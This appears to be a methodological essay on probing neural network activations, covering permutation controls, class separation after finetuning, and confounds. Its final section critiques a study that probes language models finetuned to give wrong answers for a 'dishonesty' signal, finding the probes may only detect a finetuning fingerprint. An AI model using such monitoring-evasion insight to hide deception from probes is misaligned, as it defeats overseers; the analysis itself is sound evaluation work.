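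Codelength is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether a representation has a simple structure that matches the labels, but it does not count any labels used to build the representation. In the coin-flip shift from the previous section, the labels are incompressible and should take 1 bit each. With the classes four standard deviations apart, each would take less than 0.1 bits once the probe has learned the direction of the shift, because the receiver's activations already encode the labels. A fair count would require rebuilding the representation at every step from only the labels already sent, then using it to encode the next block.

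### Repeating the whole procedure

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common shuffled-label control, which randomly reorders the probe's training labels but leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. This check is sound when the hidden states were produced without the labels.

Shuffling the labels after the shift gives a misleading result for the coin-flip shift. A probe trained on the original coin flips scores about 98%, and one trained on shuffled flips scores about 50% on average. The original labels seem to have a 48-point advantage, even though they are also meaningless. If the researcher instead repeats the shift with new coin flips, the new probe also scores about 98% and the advantage disappears.

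In a brain-scan simulation by Kassraian-Fard and colleagues, a classifier reached 91% accuracy on pure noise after feature selection on the whole dataset. Shuffling the labels after the selection would reduce accuracy to about 50% and make the 91% look impressive, whereas shuffling them before the selection would give about 91% again.

*Merging microarray data, robust feature selection, and predicting prognosis in prostate cancer* shuffled the labels of real cancer samples 50 times and repeated the gene selection each time. The resulting classifiers used between 11 and 27 genes and fit the shuffled training labels perfectly in every run, so perfect training accuracy on the original labels was not evidence of a signal.

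For a label-built representation, the full procedure is:

1. Split the examples into a training part and a test part, keeping related examples such as paraphrases together.
2. Build the representation using only the training part. This includes choosing the prompt, the layer and any settings.
3. Freeze the result and apply it to the test examples without using their labels.
4. Train the probe on the training part.
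5. Score the probe on the test part.
6. Shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and repeat steps 1 to 5, starting from the original activations. Related examples that share a label must still share one after the shuffle.
7. Repeat step 6 many times. If B is the number of shuffled runs and m of them score at least as high as the real run, the p-value is (1 + m)/(B + 1).

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) explains why this test is valid. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is one of B + 1 equally likely ones, and every labelling has gone through the same procedure. The chance that the real run ranks in the top 5% is then at most 5%. This is true even if the procedure leaks labels, because the leak raises the shuffled scores as well.

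*Excess Separability* treats above-chance scores on randomly shuffled labels as a sign of a leak, usually in how the analyst standardised the activations or split the data.

With B shuffled runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 runs. That takes a lot of compute when each run finetunes a large model. Even one or two shuffled runs are worth doing, because a held-out score far above chance would show that the construction can produce separation without any signal. If the researcher fixed the representation before looking at any labels, as with a prompt written in advance, shuffling the labels for the probe alone is enough.

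The spread of the shuffled scores shows how large an effect must be to stand out from chance. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests probes on models of electrical brain activity. In one task, the AUROC was 0.793, and 100 shuffled runs of the same pipeline averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. In another, distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the AUROC was 0.687, and the shuffled runs averaged 0.498 with a standard deviation of 0.090. The second result is only about two standard deviations above the shuffled mean, which the AUROC alone doesn't show.

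A low p-value shows that the labels are related to the activations, but the relation may come only from a confound, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the confound. It does not show that the new representation is better than the old one, because a probe on the original activations might have passed the same test. To test the gain, a researcher can score both probes on the same held-out examples and count those that only one of them gets right. Suppose only the new probe is right on 60 independent examples and only the old one is right on 40. The difference is 20. With no real improvement, the difference would have a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so this is moderate evidence of a gain.

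### Steps that are easy to leave out

Any step that uses the labels can make the test misleading if the shuffled runs skip it. Alve simulated health studies with 40 participants and no real effect, in which the analyst tried several classifiers and reported the one that did best on validation data. With eight candidates, shuffling the labels only after this choice gave a false alarm in 24% of the simulations, compared with 4% when every shuffled run repeated the choice. These figures are rough because each setting had only 25 to 30 simulations. The rates differ because repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUROCs from 0.667 to 0.719, so a result of 0.69 would count as significant only if the shuffled runs skipped the search.

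Researchers often also use the labels to split the data, so that each part has a similar mix of classes. When they do, each shuffled run needs a new split based on the shuffled labels.

If the claim is about a pattern across layers, the shuffled runs must preserve the relationship between layers. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed all 48 blocks of a protein-structure model to find where information about binding pockets first becomes decodable. Their rule required several consecutive layers to score above a threshold. They shuffled the labels within each protein, refitted the probes and used the same shuffle at every layer. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a chance success at one layer often continues into the next, and separate shuffles for each layer would have hidden this. With shuffled labels, a rule that required three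 consecutive layers still found a starting point in 12% to 17% of runs. Requiring five reduced this to between 4% and 7%, close to the intended 5%.

*Excess Separability* measured the effect of leaving the probe's training out of a significance test. In simulations with no real effect, it compared two tests with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%. One resampled the examples but kept the fitted probe fixed, and gave false alarms in 3% to 9% of cases. The other shuffled the labels and refitted the probe each time, and its rate was about 2%. Resampling accounts for chance variation in which examples the probe is scored on, but not in the weights it learns.

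Refitting a linear probe after each label shuffle can be quick if the representation was built without the labels. With ridge regression, the probe's held-out scores are Πy, where y is the list of labels and the matrix Π depends only on the activations and the split. Each shuffle then only requires multiplying Π by the new labels. For one layer with 1,000 examples per group, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for full refitting. The shortcut fails for a representation built from the labels, because the activations, and therefore Π, change with the labels.

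The method compares how well probes at different layers separate the benchmark questions a model may have seen in training from unseen ones. Differences in wording also affect this separation, by different amounts at different layers, so the method estimates their effect from two groups of unseen questions and subtracts it. The estimate depends on how the unseen questions happen to be divided, but the method treated it as exact in the shuffled runs, which still left out this source of variation.

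In a test on a model whose developers had deliberately included benchmark questions in its training data, one of four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075. Across eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.31 times that of the shuffled scores. When the test included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

For a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Adding the variance of the correction multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65. The result is then only 1.48 standard deviations above the mean, so the p-value rises to about 0.07.

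The original result was doubtful for other reasons too. It came from questions that appeared 7 times in the training data, while questions that appeared 50 times gave no significant result. The effect also changed sign when the probe read only the question instead of the full record. Even 0.0745 may be too low, because the calculation assumes errors in the correction are independent of the main comparison, but the two share some questions.

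## Separation that fits the training classes

A gain in probe accuracy can carry over to new examples, and disappear when the labels are shuffled, even if the representation has not improved in general. Training may have separated one set of classes by discarding other information from the activations. To check for this, researchers have to probe the same activations for different classes.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained eight networks with each of nine loss functions. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, is the many-class version of the logistic loss. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the activations just before the final classifier. The probes classified images from eight other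 datasets, including car models, flowers and dishes of food.

Their index of class separation is

R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance overall)

The cosine distance between two lists of activations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. If images of the same class are 0.2 apart on average and images in general are 0.5 apart, R² is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. R² reaches 1 when all images of a class point in the same direction. For classes of equal size, R² is the share of the variance that lies between the class means after every list of activations is rescaled to length one. It therefore measures how prominent the classes are rather than the Mahalanobis distance D, which determines the accuracy of the best probe.

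The table shows five of the nine losses. The last two columns give the accuracy of linear probes on frozen activations.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Mean of eight other datasets | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 74% | 54.8% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 71% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 66% | 36.7% |
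| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 48% | 15.3% |

All eight alternatives to softmax separated the ImageNet classes more than softmax did, and all but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But softmax's activations gave the highest accuracy on most of the other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation (R²) and mean accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

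### Changing the separation directly

The nine loss functions differ in many ways, so the correlation alone is limited evidence that separation causes the poorer transfer. Kornblith and colleagues therefore varied only the temperature, τ, of one loss, cosine softmax. This loss computes the cosine between an image's activations and each class's weights, divides it by τ, and turns the results into probabilities.

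At a higher temperature, the network needs a larger difference in cosine to reach a low loss. Suppose an image's cosine with its own class is 0.1 higher than its cosine with each of the other 999 classes. At τ = 0.01, the correct class gets a probability of 1/(1 + 999e^(−10)), or 96%, so the loss can't fall much further. At τ = 0.08, the same difference gives a probability of only 0.3%, and reaching 96% would take a difference of 0.8. Training at the higher temperature therefore keeps pulling images of the same class together long after the network classifies them correctly.

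| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Cars | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 72.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, but accuracy on car models fell by another 19 points. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed this drop. The temperature results are much stronger evidence than the comparison between loss functions, although temperature may also affect training in ways that R² doesn't capture.

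Accuracy can also improve without greater separation. Training softmax networks on more heavily altered copies of the photographs raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation (R²) stayed at about 0.35.

### Overfitting to classes

More separated activations were better for training new classifiers on the original classes. Kornblith and colleagues discarded the networks' final classifiers and trained new ones for the same thousand classes, using 40,000 images from the ImageNet validation set. They tested the new classifiers on the other 10,000. Softmax activations now did worst, and the networks with greater separation did substantially better. We would expect this from the earlier formula for limited training data, since there were only 40 training images per class.

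The networks had not trained on any of these 50,000 images, so Kornblith and colleagues describe the more separated representations as overfit to the training classes, not to the training images. By the usual measure, the gap between training and validation accuracy, the softmax networks overfit more (93.6% and 77.0%) than the cosine softmax networks (92.5% and 77.9%). Cosine softmax was also more accurate than softmax on sketches of the ImageNet classes (24.8% compared with 21.8%). The networks trained on permuted labels, by contrast, had memorised individual images.

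The Pets dataset, which contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs, is an exception that supports this explanation. On Pets, a little more separation than in the softmax networks improved the probes slightly, and 25 of the breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's answers into breeds, without training a probe, gave 71.2% accuracy. The same method gave 4.0% on car models, none of which are ImageNet classes. Extreme separation made the probes on Pets worse. Their accuracy was 84.7% with squared error, compared with 92.0% with softmax.

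Networks trained with different losses had similar activations in most layers and differed consistently only in about the last third. When Kornblith and colleagues finetuned whole networks on the new datasets instead of freezing them, the choice of loss had little effect on accuracy. On a dataset of car models, softmax and cosine softmax networks both reached 91.3%, although probes on their frozen activations had differed by almost 24 points. A poor probe result on the last layer therefore shows that this layer lost information, which earlier layers may still contain.

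### What shrinking the classes removes

Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks does not require it to distinguish one car model from another. Differences between car models are variation within the class "car", and reducing that variation helps the network separate cars from trucks.

Suppose two car models have means 4 units apart along some direction, and the spread within each model is 1. The best probe for telling them apart is then 98% accurate. If training reduces the gap to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, accuracy falls to 69%. But if training shrinks the gap and the spread by the same factor, D is still 4 and the best probe is as accurate as before. R² for cars and trucks would rise in both cases, so a high R² does not by itself show that the network has discarded anything.

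Two details suggest that the image classifiers lost information, or at least made it much harder to extract. Kornblith and colleagues chose the probe's penalty separately on held-out data, which should compensate for much of the effect of simple shrinkage. The more separated networks also had many more activations at exactly zero. Before the final classifier, 92.8% of activations were non-zero in softmax networks, compared with less than 25% in networks trained with cosine softmax or squared error. If an activation is zero for two images, rescaling it can't recover a difference between them.

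Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, derive a condition for when new classes merge. They analyse a two-layer network with random starting weights after one step of training on two classes. If those classes are of equal size, the part of the network's features that comes from training depends on a new input x only through βᵀx, where β is half the difference between the two classes' mean inputs. New classes separate when βᵀx is large in magnitude at their means and has opposite signs, and merge when it is large with the same sign.

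For example, let the training classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so that β is (2, 0). Two new classes with means (1, 3) and (1, −3) are 6 units apart, but βᵀx is 2 for both means, so the trained part of the features does not separate them. In effect, the network assigns both to the first training class. Two other new classes with means (1, 3) and (−1, 3) are only 2 units apart, but βᵀx is 2 for one mean and −2 for the other, so training separates them, in effect assigning each to a different training class.

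A result for a single training step may not hold for a fully trained network, but experiments by Yoo and colleagues on real photographs are consistent with it. New classes usually formed better clusters when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding more training classes improved the clusters only when the added classes were related to the new ones.

This may explain why results on images conflict over whether tight classes help or harm. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites work by Galanti and colleagues in which the tightening carries over to new classes, and a 2023 result that preventing some of the tightening during pretraining improves transfer. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that tight classes can help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs, but that the compression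 may remove features needed for other tasks. A network can also leave room for other distinctions by shrinking its classes mainly along the directions between their means, as in the image models of Luthra and colleagues.

### Finetuning BERT

Language models usually learn to separate a set of classes during finetuning, after they have learned a broad representation from text. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, measured how this changes the geometry of BERT without having to choose a type of probe. Their method groups the labelled examples as follows:

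1. Treat every example as a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the smallest convex region around the merged points would overlap a cluster with a different label. In that case, try the next closest pair.
3. Repeat until no more merges are possible.

If one cluster per label remains, a linear classifier can fit the training examples perfectly. The distance between two clusters is the widest gap that a hyperplane can leave between them.

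Zhou and Srikumar applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base before and after finetuning it on each of five tasks. The table gives the smallest distance between any two labels and the test accuracy of their best classifier, which was not always linear.

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 0.78 | 4.23 | 77.5% | 81.6% |
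| Function of a preposition | 0.33 | 2.69 | 86.1% | 88.4% |
| Part of speech | 0.30 | 0.77 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.42 | 4.73 | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.35 | 1.08 | 91.5% | 94.8% |

The labels moved apart in every task, and accuracy rose, but larger increases in distance did not reliably come with larger gains in accuracy. The smallest distance between labels grew elevenfold for relations between nouns and threefold for grammatical dependencies, yet accuracy rose by about three points in both. These are raw distances, which would also grow if finetuning only stretched the activations.

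In a second paper, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), Zhou and Srikumar tracked the clusters during finetuning. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, but largely kept their relative positions. Across pairs of labels, the correlation between the distance before finetuning and the distance afterwards stayed above 0.5, even in the higher layers.

They interpret this as a sign that finetuning keeps most of the information from pretraining. The correlation only weakly supports that, because it concerns only distances between the labels of the finetuning task. Their analysis ignores the structure within each cluster, as they acknowledge, and that is where the image classifiers lost information.

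In a more direct test of this, they finetuned BERT-base on three tasks in turn. They then trained new two-layer neural network probes to predict the function of a preposition, which has 40 possible labels.

| BERT finetuned on | Labels that moved away from their nearest neighbour | Labels that moved closer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.8% |
| Function of a preposition | 40 | 0 | 89.6% |
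| Role of a preposition | 27 | 13 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so finetuning on it can pull prepositions together. All 40 preposition functions moved closer to their nearest neighbours, and accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Finetuning on the closely related role task increased both the distances and accuracy, much as greater separation helped with Pets. The loss from part-of-speech tagging is modest compared with the collapse on car models, and the functions were still linearly separable in the training data, but it clearly shows that finetuning on one set of classes can make a finer distinction harder to decode.

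Finetuning also failed to help in one case where the model had been finetuned on the same task the probe tested. In BERT-small, accuracy on the function of prepositions fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only such case among five model sizes and five tasks, so it could be a chance result. Zhou and Srikumar point out that it was also the case where finetuning produced the largest mismatch between training and test examples. The correlation between label distances in the two sets fell from 0.82 to 0.44. The model may have fit its arrangement of the labels too closely to the training examples.

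Other early experiments followed the design of the image study by training linear classifiers for new tasks on finetuned, frozen models. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) finetuned the language model RoBERTa to classify sentiment, and standard finetuning gave worse results on six other tasks than any alternative method. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) reports average scores on twelve other tasks after finetuning on a question-answering dataset. A standard method scored 37.6, and the best method for limiting the damage scored 49.5. Much of the loss is therefore avoidable, and depends on the finetuning method as well as the task.

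### Does the trade-off hold in newer language models?

Ordinary pretraining does not seem to cause this kind of collapse in language models. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) sorted the activations of 14 models by the token that came next and grouped similar tokens into ten categories. In all but one unusual model, 4% to 12% of the variance was between categories, while 79% to 91% was between contexts with the same next token.

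Abrahao argues that the model needs this variation, because activations must differ between contexts if the choice between two tokens in a category depends on the context. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves a minimum spread proportional to the information the context carries about the choice. A classifier of cars and trucks doesn't need this variation, because its loss doesn't depend on which car model is in the picture. The same is true of a language model finetuned only to classify, so the result doesn't guarantee a minimum spread for such a model.

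Short finetuning runs may end before classes collapse much. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence that classes collapsed in BERT during a standard number of training steps on two text datasets. Longer runs can damage abilities other than classification. In *CLSGen* (2026), a language model trained only to classify had virtually lost its ability to generate text after 11 passes through the data.

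However, when a model stops showing an ability in its output, that is weak evidence about its activations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then finetuned them on text that used only half of the rules (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*). The models soon stopped using the other half in their output. But when one of these deleted rules appeared in the input, they still represented it like an equivalent rule that had been kept, and could still use it to predict what followed. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and finetuned on one behaved similarly. Finetuning still trained these models to predict tokens, so a pure classification loss might erase information sooner.

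An old probe that stops working is also weak evidence that the model has lost information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes that fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still fully recoverable. When the researchers instead trained a model to remove the parts of its activations that a probe's reconstruction missed, new probes failed too, though the model predicted text as well as before. Only a new probe trained on the changed activations can show whether information was lost or moved.

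The effect on other tasks varies. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) finetuned models that turn texts into vectors for search and found only small changes on a broad benchmark of other tasks. *ChEmbed* (2025) reports large gains for a similar model on the chemistry papers it was finetuned for, but lower scores on two search tasks with encyclopedia articles. Its geometric analysis is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't establish that the geometry caused the lower scores.

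Finetuning can also improve performance on related tasks. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finetuned four language models on one dataset of reviews labelled by sentiment and tested them on another. All four models improved on the second dataset, whichever dataset was used for finetuning. Both datasets had the same classes, just as many of the breeds in Pets were also training classes.

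The trade-off therefore also occurs in language models, but less generally than in the image classifiers. It is most likely when someone finetunes a model for a long time on classification alone and then needs a distinction that is missing from the labels. A researcher can check for it by training new probes, before and after finetuning, for the finetuned task and several unrelated properties. If accuracy rises on the task and falls on the other properties, the model has specialised.

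### The model before training

The separated classes in the image study are salient in the trained networks in all three senses. Probes can decode them from new images, they account for a large share of the variation, and the final classifier uses them to produce the network's output. But these networks started from random weights, so their separation of a thousand ImageNet classes comes from training on those classes. It cannot show that the classes were prominent or in use before training.

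A finetuned language model is a less extreme case because pretraining may already have made the property decodable. A probe's accuracy on the finetuned model therefore reflects both how decodable the property was before finetuning and what finetuning added. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), for example, AUROC for telling "honest" from "dishonest" conditions was already between 0.725 and 0.838 before finetuning, and finetuning raised it by between 0.162 and 0.275.

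The most direct way to test whether a finetuned model represents a property similarly to the original model is to train a probe on the original and apply it unchanged to the finetuned one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes for harmful requests passed this test in four model families, even though later training had rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. The later models therefore separated harmful from harmless requests largely by using structure that the original models already had.

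Finetuning results can provide some evidence about the original model if the test examples require more than the finetuning data taught. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), Mehri and Schütze took facts such as the continent of each city and replaced the answers with arbitrary animals. A model might learn to answer "crab" for Paris without being shown that "crab" stands for Europe. They then tested whether it also answered "crab" for Munich, which was not in the finetuning data.

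All eleven models learned the animals for the finetuning examples perfectly, regardless of how they had represented the original facts, but their accuracy on new examples depended on that representation. Within each model, this accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 kinds of facts with how well a linear probe could decode the original answers before finetuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and finetuning examples.

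If a model finetuned on a few cities also performs well on new ones, this is thus evidence that it already represented the new cities' continents in a linearly decodable form. This evidence is weaker when the finetuning data is large enough to teach the distinction from scratch, as ImageNet was for the image classifiers.

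## Separation that follows something correlated with the label

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label and lets a probe predict the label without using the property of interest. A probe that relies entirely on a confound can still pass both held-out tests and shuffled-label controls. To detect the problem, researchers need examples in which the confound and the property predict different labels.

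Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a simple example that accuracy can't reveal a confound. Let T be the property and C the confound, each either 0 or 1. One probe's score is T, and the other's is T + C/2. On the second probe, every example with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every example with T = 0 scores at most 0.5. Both probes therefore have an AUROC of 1, but the second probe's score also changes when only the confound changes.

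### Measuring a probe's dependence on a confound

Klein measured this dependence by editing texts. In one task, linear probes predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and the confound was whether it was positive about the food. In the training reviews, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Klein compared the probes' scores before and after someone rewrote only the part about the food. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the edit moved the service score by half the average score gap between reviews with good and bad service.

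The table shows the results for this task and three others, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The ranges cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Property | Confound | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person ("I", "my") | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
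| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For comparison, replacing neutral words with synonyms typically changed the scores by 0.01 to 0.06. More accurate probes were not reliably less sensitive to the confound.

The last two rows suggest that the dependence comes mainly from the probe's training data. In ordinary product reviews, negation is much more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while the first person is about equally common in both. But when Klein selected training reviews so that each feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, the probes depended more on the first person than on negation. When the training data had no such correlation, the average shift was within 0.08 of zero in every task except the restaurant reviews. In that task, opinions of the service and the food lie along similar directions in the activations,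 so a difference-of-means probe for one partly responds to the other even without a correlation.

The exact figures depend on the quality of the edits, which two language models checked. Some edits that removed a negation probably also made the opinion stronger, for instance by changing "not good" to "bad".

### Subtracting a confound

Researchers often try to remove a confound by regression: they predict the activations from the confound and subtract the prediction. This can also remove the property. Suppose T and C are now 1 or −1, each value is equally common, and their correlation is ρ. If a and b are the directions in which the property and the confound shift the activations, then

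h = aT + bC + noise

Regressing h on C alone estimates the confound's effect as b + ρa, because C is correlated with T. Subtracting the prediction leaves a(T − ρC) plus noise. The class means then differ by 2a(1 − ρ²), whereas the property originally contributed 2a. If the property and the confound agree in 90% of examples, ρ is 0.8 and only 36% of that contribution remains, and if they always agree, none of it remains, however large a is.

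A better method compares examples that have the same label but different values of the confound. The means of the two groups differ by 2b, with no contribution from a. Klein removes this direction before training one of the probes. In Qwen, this reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 and to the first person from 0.17 to 0.07, with an AUROC equivalent to that of ordinary logistic regression. But the method needs some examples in which the property and the confound disagree, because without them no calculation on the same data can separate the two.

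### Reasoning types in Qwen3-14B

A June 2026 study by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, had this problem. It examined whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deduction (deriving what must follow from the premises), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (looking for the best explanation). It used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

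Sahoo and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 32 of 40 that predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation, and the result passed a permutation test. They then used regression to remove three "format" features from the activations: the benchmark each question came from, the number of answer options, and the length of the model's response. A new probe on the remaining activations was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

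The drop to chance was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark. Removing the benchmark's effect subtracts the mean activation of each benchmark's questions, which is also the mean for each type. All three types then have a mean of zero, apart from a small remainder left by the regression penalty. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when all class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant one. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If every class has the same mean, the predictor's output is the same at each class mean, and a constant predictor with that output does at least as well. The logistic loss is convex, so the best logistic regression gives every question the same class probabilities.

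The result would have been the same if Qwen3-14B had a genuine representation of deduction, since subtracting the LogiQA mean would have removed that too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and suggest removing only the option count and response length. That would probably leave much of the separation, because a probe still distinguished LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when they used only four-option questions. Removing response length is also questionable, because the model writes its response after computing these activations, and different types of reasoning may need responses of different lengths.

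The accuracy reported for the option count seems to be an error. The αNLI questions have two options and all the others have four, so a probe given only this number could identify every abductive question and guess between the other two types, for an accuracy of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 67%. Sahoo and colleagues describe their reported 33.3% as partial separation, but a probe that ignored the option count would get the same score.

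Sahoo and colleagues give two further arguments that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. In one, they used activation similarity to compare the model's written reasoning with a description of each reasoning type. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they consider only slightly above the 33.3% expected by chance. However, if the figure covers all 750 questions, chance variation has a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points, so the difference is about five standard deviations. The written reasoning does vary with the benchmark, although this could reflect subject matter as much as strategy. The low agreement could also mean that the similarity measure is crude.

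The other argument used steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text. The vector pointed from the mean activation for one type of reasoning to the mean for another. Any large enough vector can change a model's output, so the researchers compared this one with 20 random vectors of the same length. They steered the model on at most 15 questions that it had answered incorrectly. With the reasoning vector, it answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for the random vectors. Five random vectors did at least as well as the reasoning vector, so the p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

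Without the random-direction control, the 40% might have looked like an effect of changing the type of reasoning. But the experiment was too small to show that the direction has no function. The difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question out of 15, and the real direction would have had to beat all 20 random ones to reach a p-value below 0.05. Correcting wrong answers is also an indirect test of whether the model switched to another type of reasoning.

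The study's main methodological point, that these data cannot distinguish the type of reasoning from the source of the question, still stands. Neither the 100% accuracy nor the drop to 33.5% is therefore evidence about whether the model represents reasoning types. A better design would use several benchmarks for each type and test the probe on benchmarks it was not trained on. For example, a probe trained on LogiQA could be tested on questions from FOLIO, another deductive benchmark. Success would be much better evidence that the model represents reasoning types, although the two benchmarks might still share some vocabulary.

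Another option is to write questions whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request needs, using three labels per request. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94% of the time, while classifiers that used only the text did so 83–86% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the text classifiers' fell to 36–39%. The probe's lead was larger on the misleading requests, which suggests that it uses more than surface wording. But its accuracy still fell by 34 points, which suggests that it also relies partly on wording, unless these requests were harder for other reasons.

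### Models finetuned to give wrong answers

The label can also coincide with the model that produced the activations. In a May 2026 study, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari made two variants of each of five language models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One variant was finetuned on correct answers to questions in the TruthfulQA dataset, and the other on plausible but incorrect answers, both with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Zolfaghari then trained probes to distinguish the activations of the "honest" variant from those of the "dishonest" one.

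In four of the models, linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. In the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, the best AUROC was 0.9997. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on questions from MMLU, a set of school and university exam questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.993 for the four larger models and 0.913 for Pythia. With shuffled labels, AUROC was about 0.5, and response length did not predict the label.

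None of these tests can show that the probes detect honesty, because every "honest" activation comes from one set of weights and every "dishonest" activation from another. Suppose finetuning shifts activations by an average amount, whatever the input, with a shift of f_D in the dishonest variant and f_H in the honest one. The two classes then differ by f_D − f_H, and a probe can succeed by detecting this difference. It would also succeed on MMLU, because the same two variants produced those activations. A probe that detects which variant produced an activation would therefore transfer well to new questions.

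Zolfaghari tested for such a fingerprint by finetuning two control variants, A and B, on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction. Probes separated A from B with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models. Finetuning alone can therefore produce almost all of the separation in the main experiment.

Zolfaghari nevertheless considers the fingerprint largely separate from the honesty signal, because the two directions had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because the control experiment measures f_B − f_A, while the fingerprint in the main experiment is f_D − f_H. If each finetuning run shifts the activations in its own direction, the two differences will be nearly perpendicular even if the honesty probe detects only the fingerprint. For the same reason, removing the control direction from the activations does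 not remove f_D − f_H.

Zolfaghari also tested the probes on 106 reworded questions at each of three levels: replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. Zolfaghari attributes the drop to the probes' dependence on the wording of the training questions.

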